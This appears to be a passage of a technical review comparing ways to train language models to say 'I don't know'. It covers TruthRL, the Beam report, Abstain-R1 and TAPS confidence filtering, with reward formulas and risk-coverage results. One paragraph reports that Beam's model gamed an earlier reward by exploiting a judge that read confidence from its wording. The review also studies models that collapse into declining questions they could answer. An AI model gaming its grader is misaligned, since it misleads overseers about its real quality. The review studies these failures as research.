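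The second reason fits some of TruthRL's results better than others. With documents, Llama got about half of CRAG right when it answered everything, so its gains and losses roughly canceled out. Without documents, Qwen got only 35% right even after training for accuracy alone, so answering everything would have lost points. Yet it did not collapse after TruthRL training, when it declined about two-thirds of those questions and got three-quarters of the rest right. If the training questions were as hard for it as the test questions, some other condition for collapse must not have been met. Most likely, the model could separate easy questions from hard ones well enough that penalties on the hard ones did not stop it from answering the easy ones. A milder penalty would also weaken that effect.

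Many models would start training with an average reward below zero if the questions were hard. On AA-Omniscience, a public test of factual knowledge that scores answers +1, −1 or 0, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025, according to Che and colleagues. Anyone who trains on questions of that difficulty should track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, because the average reward can rise during a collapse.

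### Beam: calibration in a full training pipeline

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this kind of reward in training an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained one version for coding and other agent work and another, the "alignment teacher", for accuracy, safety and helpfulness, then combined them. Questions that taught the alignment teacher when to abstain made up about 3% of its reinforcement training.

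Reflection generated the questions from documents in Beam's pre-training data. One was about which north Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (the answer is Wick Fowler). Filters removed questions with false premises, several valid answers, or answers that change over time. The training therefore covered questions whose answers the model didn't know, but not unanswerable questions.

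The model rarely abstained at first, so Reflection began with a small supervised stage, as Goldberg had proposed in 2023. About two-thirds of the examples in that stage were abstentions and one-third were correct answers, all taken from an earlier Beam checkpoint's replies.

Reflection then sampled 16 replies to each candidate question and dropped any question whose replies all earned the same reward. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, which gives the same 50% threshold as $r = 0$.

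Reflection says it made this selection to keep every question informative, but the selection may also have protected Beam from collapse. If the bands are evenly spaced, the average reward starts near 0.5, which is only possible if right and wrong answers are about equally common. The gains and losses from answering then roughly cancel out, whereas in Che's experiment the losses were much larger.

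Reflection's own analysis of its training runs contains the same factor as the collapse law. The company models how a behaviour's log-odds $L$ change during training as

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,\pi(1 - \pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of replies that show the behaviour, $g$ is its advantage in reward and $k$ is a constant. A behaviour that is almost absent hardly changes, however well it pays. This explains both why Beam needed examples of abstention at the start and why a model that has stopped answering finds it hard to resume.

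An earlier version of the reward had five levels and scored confident correct answers higher than hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection switched to three levels and told the judge to count a hedged answer as an abstention.

Confident errors became less common as training went on. To check whether this was only because the model declined more questions of every kind, Reflection grouped 117 held-out questions by how often the model had answered them correctly before this training. Accuracy stayed about the same on the questions the model already knew. Reflection concludes that the training changed when the model answers and did not teach it new facts. The sample is small, but comparing accuracy on already-known questions is the right way to detect over-refusal.

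Before the reinforcement stage, reasoning for longer made the model more likely to commit to a wrong answer, much as Kirichenko and Thakur found in other models. Of the test questions it declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort. After the reinforcement stage, that figure was 12%.

Reflection did not test why. One plausible explanation is that longer reasoning produces more candidate answers, and a model that loses reward for errors learns not to give a weak one. The supervised examples alone were evidently not enough, because they already covered six levels of reasoning effort and the 41% was measured after that stage. Part of the fall could also reflect a change in which questions were counted, since a model that abstains more at low effort will decline some questions it would have answered before.

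All these results come from the alignment teacher. The finished Beam scored 10.8 on the AA-Omniscience index, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 6.6 but well behind GLM 5.3 at 22.6.

### Whether the habit carries over

Beam and TruthRL learned to decline questions they could not answer reliably. *Abstain-R1* instead designed a reward for unanswerable questions, giving 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing, as judged by a small language model. To earn the full reward on the payphone problem, a model would have to point out that the rate for the first sixteen minutes is missing.

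On answerable questions, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. When an answerable question is too hard for the model, guessing therefore scores higher than "I don't know", which is the opposite of TruthRL's incentive. Declining has the higher expected score only if the model's estimated probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds 50%, or 77% if it can't identify the missing information.

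After training, the model declined and gave the correct reason on 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. The extra reward for the reason accounts for little of the gain, since a model trained without that reward reached 50.2%. The supervised stage before reinforcement learning mattered far more. Without that stage, the model still declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave the correct reason for only 8.5%.

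The habit of declining partly carried over to a multiple-choice benchmark that was not used in training. Refusals of unanswerable questions there rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and needless refusals from 15.3% to 16.8%. The model got modestly better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

A change in the prompt can undo such training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for an error, so guessing scores higher on average than declining when the chance of being right is above 10%. Training with these rewards cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. In the training run they describe in most detail, errors fell sharply within about 40 updates, and accuracy rose only later.

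Wang and colleagues then trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation.

They do not explain the failure, but it may have happened because they began reinforcement learning without a supervised stage. On prompts without the instruction, the model may never have said "I don't know", and training cannot reward a reply that never occurs. Beam's supervised examples were meant to prevent this. Song's models were also given an instruction to admit ignorance in every prompt, so their high refusal rates might also drop without it.

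### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same task

*Abstain-R1* also directly compares supervised training with reinforcement learning. Both supervised versions learned from reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek V3, and the second was also trained on the questions used for reinforcement learning.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 3B | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined with correct reason |
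|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Supervised, more data | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The larger supervised run gave the best refusals. The gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions was 54 points after that run and 48 after reinforcement. But reinforcement gave the most right answers, because it lost fewer of them in training, and it did not need a stronger model to write the reasoning.

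Wei and colleagues report a result that seems to favor reinforcement learning much more clearly. They trained Llama on CRAG's factual questions and tested it on school mathematics. After R-Tuning, the model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%.

The supervised targets probably explain much of this difference. Training on CRAG's original answers, which included no abstentions, also cut the mathematics score, to 16.3%. When Wei and colleagues instead trained the model on its own reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", it solved 79.5% of the mathematics problems and declined 0.9%. Short factual answers seem to have taught the model to stop working problems out, and declining a problem is reasonable when it hasn't been worked out. Supervised training on the model's own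 reasoning can therefore avoid most of this damage, though on CRAG itself the resulting model was wrong far more often than TruthRL.

A fairer comparison would use questions whose correct label doesn't depend on what the model knows, because those labels can't go out of date during supervised training. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) sets up a task that can meet this condition. The model gets a time-sensitive question with a text, or facts extracted from one, and has to give the right answer or reply "No Answer". If the text lists a club's managers up to 2010 and the question is about 2015, "No Answer" remains the correct label throughout training.

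## Training for accuracy and deciding afterwards which answers to withhold

The TruthRL study did not compare TruthRL with an ordinary model that withholds its least confident answers until it declines as many questions as TruthRL does. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the imaginary Models A and B used earlier to explain coverage and risk, made that comparison. They ask whether a model needs to learn to abstain at all. Their alternative, TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), trains the model only to answer correctly, then uses a separate confidence score to select which answers to withhold.

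### How TAPS works

In the first stage, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 1. This reward discourages abstention, which does no harm here because the model is supposed to answer every question. In the second stage, each answer gets a confidence score, and the system shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system withhold more answers without retraining.

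Zhang and colleagues tried four scores. One is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Another, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, uses ten further sampled answers, grouped by meaning:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of samples in group $g$. If seven samples say Lisbon and three say Porto, $H$ is about 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0, which counts as full confidence. The fourth score comes from a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of its response. The researchers fitted it to the model's own right and wrong answers to the training questions.

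### Splitting risk into two parts

When a filtered model and a model trained to abstain answer the same number of questions (matched coverage), one can have lower risk only by answering more accurately, by better selecting which answers to withhold, or both.

Suppose the original model gets $W$ of $N$ questions wrong. Among the questions a method still answers, it fixes $F$ wrong answers and breaks $B$ right ones. Among those it declines, $A$ were originally wrong. The number of errors left is

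$$E = W - (F - B) - A.$$

Dividing by the number of questions answered, $cN$, gives the risk:

$$r = \frac{W/N}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}, \qquad G_{\text{ans}} = \frac{F-B}{cN}, \qquad G_{\text{dis}} = \frac{A}{(1-c)N}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ measures answering ability as the net number of answers fixed divided by the number of answers given. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures distinguishing ability as the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

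Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A filter that withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, and doesn't change the rest leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. A version of the model trained to abstain also declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original got wrong, but it corrects eight of the remaining answers and gets three wrong that were originally right. It makes 11 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 15.7%. Both methods have a distinguishing ability of 80%, so the whole difference comes from answering ability, a net gain of five correct answers in 70, or 7.1 percentage points.

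### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Averaged over the nine combinations, TruthRL compares with the untrained models as follows:

| Method | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
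|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, token probability | 59.47% | about 0 |
| Untrained model, P(True) | 74.84% | about 0 |
| Untrained model, semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

TruthRL seems much better at choosing which questions to decline when the confidence score is weak, but this advantage disappears with semantic entropy. Its average risk was still lower, at 26.9% against 31.3%. In the formula's breakdown, better answers lowered risk by about 5 points, while slightly worse choices about what to decline raised it by about 0.7.

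Coverage matters more than the averages show. At 20% coverage, each additional point of distinguishing ability lowers risk by four points. On PopQA, TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B answered only a fifth of the questions and had a higher risk than the untrained model with semantic entropy, 31.5% against 28.5%. Its answers were better, but its distinguishing ability was one point lower, and that had the larger effect on risk.

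Distinguishing ability is an imperfect measure of how well the trained model separates questions it can answer from those it can't, because the split classifies declined questions by the original model's answers.

### TAPS against three kinds of abstention training

If TruthRL's advantage comes from answering better, accuracy training should give a filtered model the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues compared TAPS with TruthRL, R-Tuning and a method introduced by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, which adjusts the reward for "I don't know" as the model's error rate changes. The table shows average risk, with each row at the coverage of the method named first:

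| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Untrained model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

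TAPS with a probe had a mean risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. Even the untrained models with a probe did better than R-Tuning or UCPO. UCPO was originally tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so it may not suit factual recall.

TAPS's mean risk was only 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it won 17 of the 27 comparisons. It won all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, where its mean risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models it won eight of 18, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher. The comparisons overlap, because each of the nine accuracy-trained models is compared with all three versions of TruthRL. TAPS looks about as good as TruthRL on ordinary chat models and better on the one reasoning model tested.

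The methods differ more clearly in how much control they give over coverage. A single TAPS model can be set to answer any share of the questions, whereas TruthRL must be retrained to change its coverage. Even with retraining, the three abstention rewards gave coverage within five points of each other in eight of the nine settings.

In a further test, Qwen 2.5 answered nearly every question when an abstention scored −1, the same as an error. Coverage fell sharply when the abstention reward rose to −0.9, although at that reward a model should decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. The drop may occur because GRPO rescales rewards, which makes abstaining equally favorable relative to an error whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 1. But coverage isn't always this hard to adjust. In Wei and colleagues' own experiment with retrieved documents, the share of declined questions more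 than doubled as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.5.

### Refitting the probe after training

Accuracy training raised accuracy in all nine settings, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's confidence signals less useful. AUROC changes were mostly modest for the two Qwen models. For Llama, the three scores that need no fitting often got much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe, which the researchers refitted on each trained model, stayed comparatively stable.

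Llama's risk at R-Tuning's coverage shows what this means in practice:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy, before training | Semantic entropy, after | Probe, before training | Refitted probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.1% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 28.3% |
| TriviaQA | 7.1% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| PopQA | 22.6% | 18.8% | 22.3% | 20.5% |

On the first two datasets, the model had become more accurate, but filtering by semantic entropy let through a larger share of wrong answers than before. With a refitted probe, risk fell on all three datasets. The gain in accuracy usually made up for scores that were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of score, model and dataset.

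Zhang and colleagues did not test why the signals weaken. One plausible reason is that the reward concentrates probability on answers the model already favours. The model's samples would then agree more often even when they are wrong, making both semantic entropy and token probabilities less reliable signs of error. A new probe can adapt by learning which activations now accompany errors.

The result suggests that accuracy training leaves usable information about errors in the activations. Showing that this information also kept its old form would require applying the original probe unchanged to the trained model. Either way, anyone who filters a model's answers should refit the probe and reset the threshold after each round of fine-tuning. The probe is only a logistic regression, so most of the work is generating and grading answers.

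### New datasets and unanswerable questions

Every question in these tests has an answer, and Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same dataset. They therefore did not test unanswerable questions or new domains, and other work suggests that both are difficult for a filter.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. On TriviaQA, this selector answered 30.9% of questions with a 14.5% error rate, while a threshold on P(True) answered 20.2% with a 23.0% error rate. On another set of search questions, the selector still beat P(True) on average without refitting, but scored slightly worse than declining everything. The researchers also trained models directly with abstention rewards, but the differences between those runs were inconclusive, though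 each run used only 504 questions.

A threshold can fail on a new dataset even when the confidence score still carries information about which answers are right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) converted P(True) into an estimated chance of being right and kept only answers above 75%. When the conversion was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, the models answered 29% of questions and did worse than if they had never answered. When it was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was merely cautious. The number of labelled questions also mattered. For one model, a threshold based on 100 questions did worse than declining everything, and one based on 200 did better.

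*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a more careful way to set the threshold, in which an upper confidence bound on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, must meet the target. If 10 of 200 test answers above a threshold are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be 8%, so a 5% target needs a stricter threshold. This method accounts for chance error in small samples but not for a change in the kind of question.

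*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this approach on unanswerable questions. It uses probes that read a model's activations before the model answers. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information worked on another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97, but transfer between different kinds of unanswerable question was unreliable. The researchers then used probes trained on other domains to decide when four models should abstain. In two of the models, this filter declined 94% to 99% of mathematics problems, including solvable ones, but none of the questions about a passage. Overall, the filter improved on the unfiltered models but did worse than a one-line instruction to abstain.

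A filter that withholds answers can do well if its training includes the right kind of unanswerable question. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Jinyuan Zhang (2026) added such a filter to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The filter used a probe trained on both answerable and unanswerable examples. Correct abstention rose from 54.6% to 74.1%, and the model lost eight right answers on 5,626 answerable questions. Training the same model to refuse brought correct abstention to 87.5%, but the model lost 140 right answers and corrected 33 wrong ones. With a higher threshold, which withholds more answers, the filter reached 92.2% correct abstention and lost 298 right answers.

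TAPS has practical limits as well. The probe needs graded answers, which came from training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 questions. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide. Semantic entropy needs neither, but it requires ten extra answers to each question, and accuracy training degraded it more. TAPS also can't explain why it withholds an answer, whereas a model trained like Abstain-R1 can point out that the payphone problem is missing the first rate.

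### The case for training abstention into the model

Proponents argue that a trustworthy model must itself express uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues call this an inherent ability, and Wei and colleagues attribute TruthRL's gains to the model better recognizing what it knows. On a hard subset of CRAG, where almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL declined 84.5% of questions and got the rest wrong, while a model trained only for accuracy answered nearly all the questions incorrectly. Zhang's comparison weakens this argument, because the CRAG test did not filter the accuracy-trained model's answers. But many people use models without a filter, and a model trained to abstain keeps that behavior wherever they run it.

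Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) provide better evidence for training in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for errors. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%. Unlike Zhang's TruthRL models, these models clearly differed from one another in how cautious they were. Whenever errors carried a penalty, they also scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence, with answers below a confidence threshold withheld afterwards. This is direct evidence that training can beat filtering by stated confidence, but not that it can beat filtering by a probe or semantic entropy.

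Mohamadi and colleagues also used "I don't know" responses to pass problems from the most cautious model to the next most cautious one. This reached 90.0% accuracy, close to that of a majority vote over 16 attempts, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Withholding an answer after the model gives it could trigger the same handover, so this benefit doesn't depend on training the model to abstain.

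The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B gave when it didn't abstain. The combination matched TAPS on TriviaQA and sometimes beat it at low coverage on the other two datasets, so learning to abstain may add something that accuracy training does not. However, adding the probe can only make the model more cautious, because the model produces no answer to the questions it declines.
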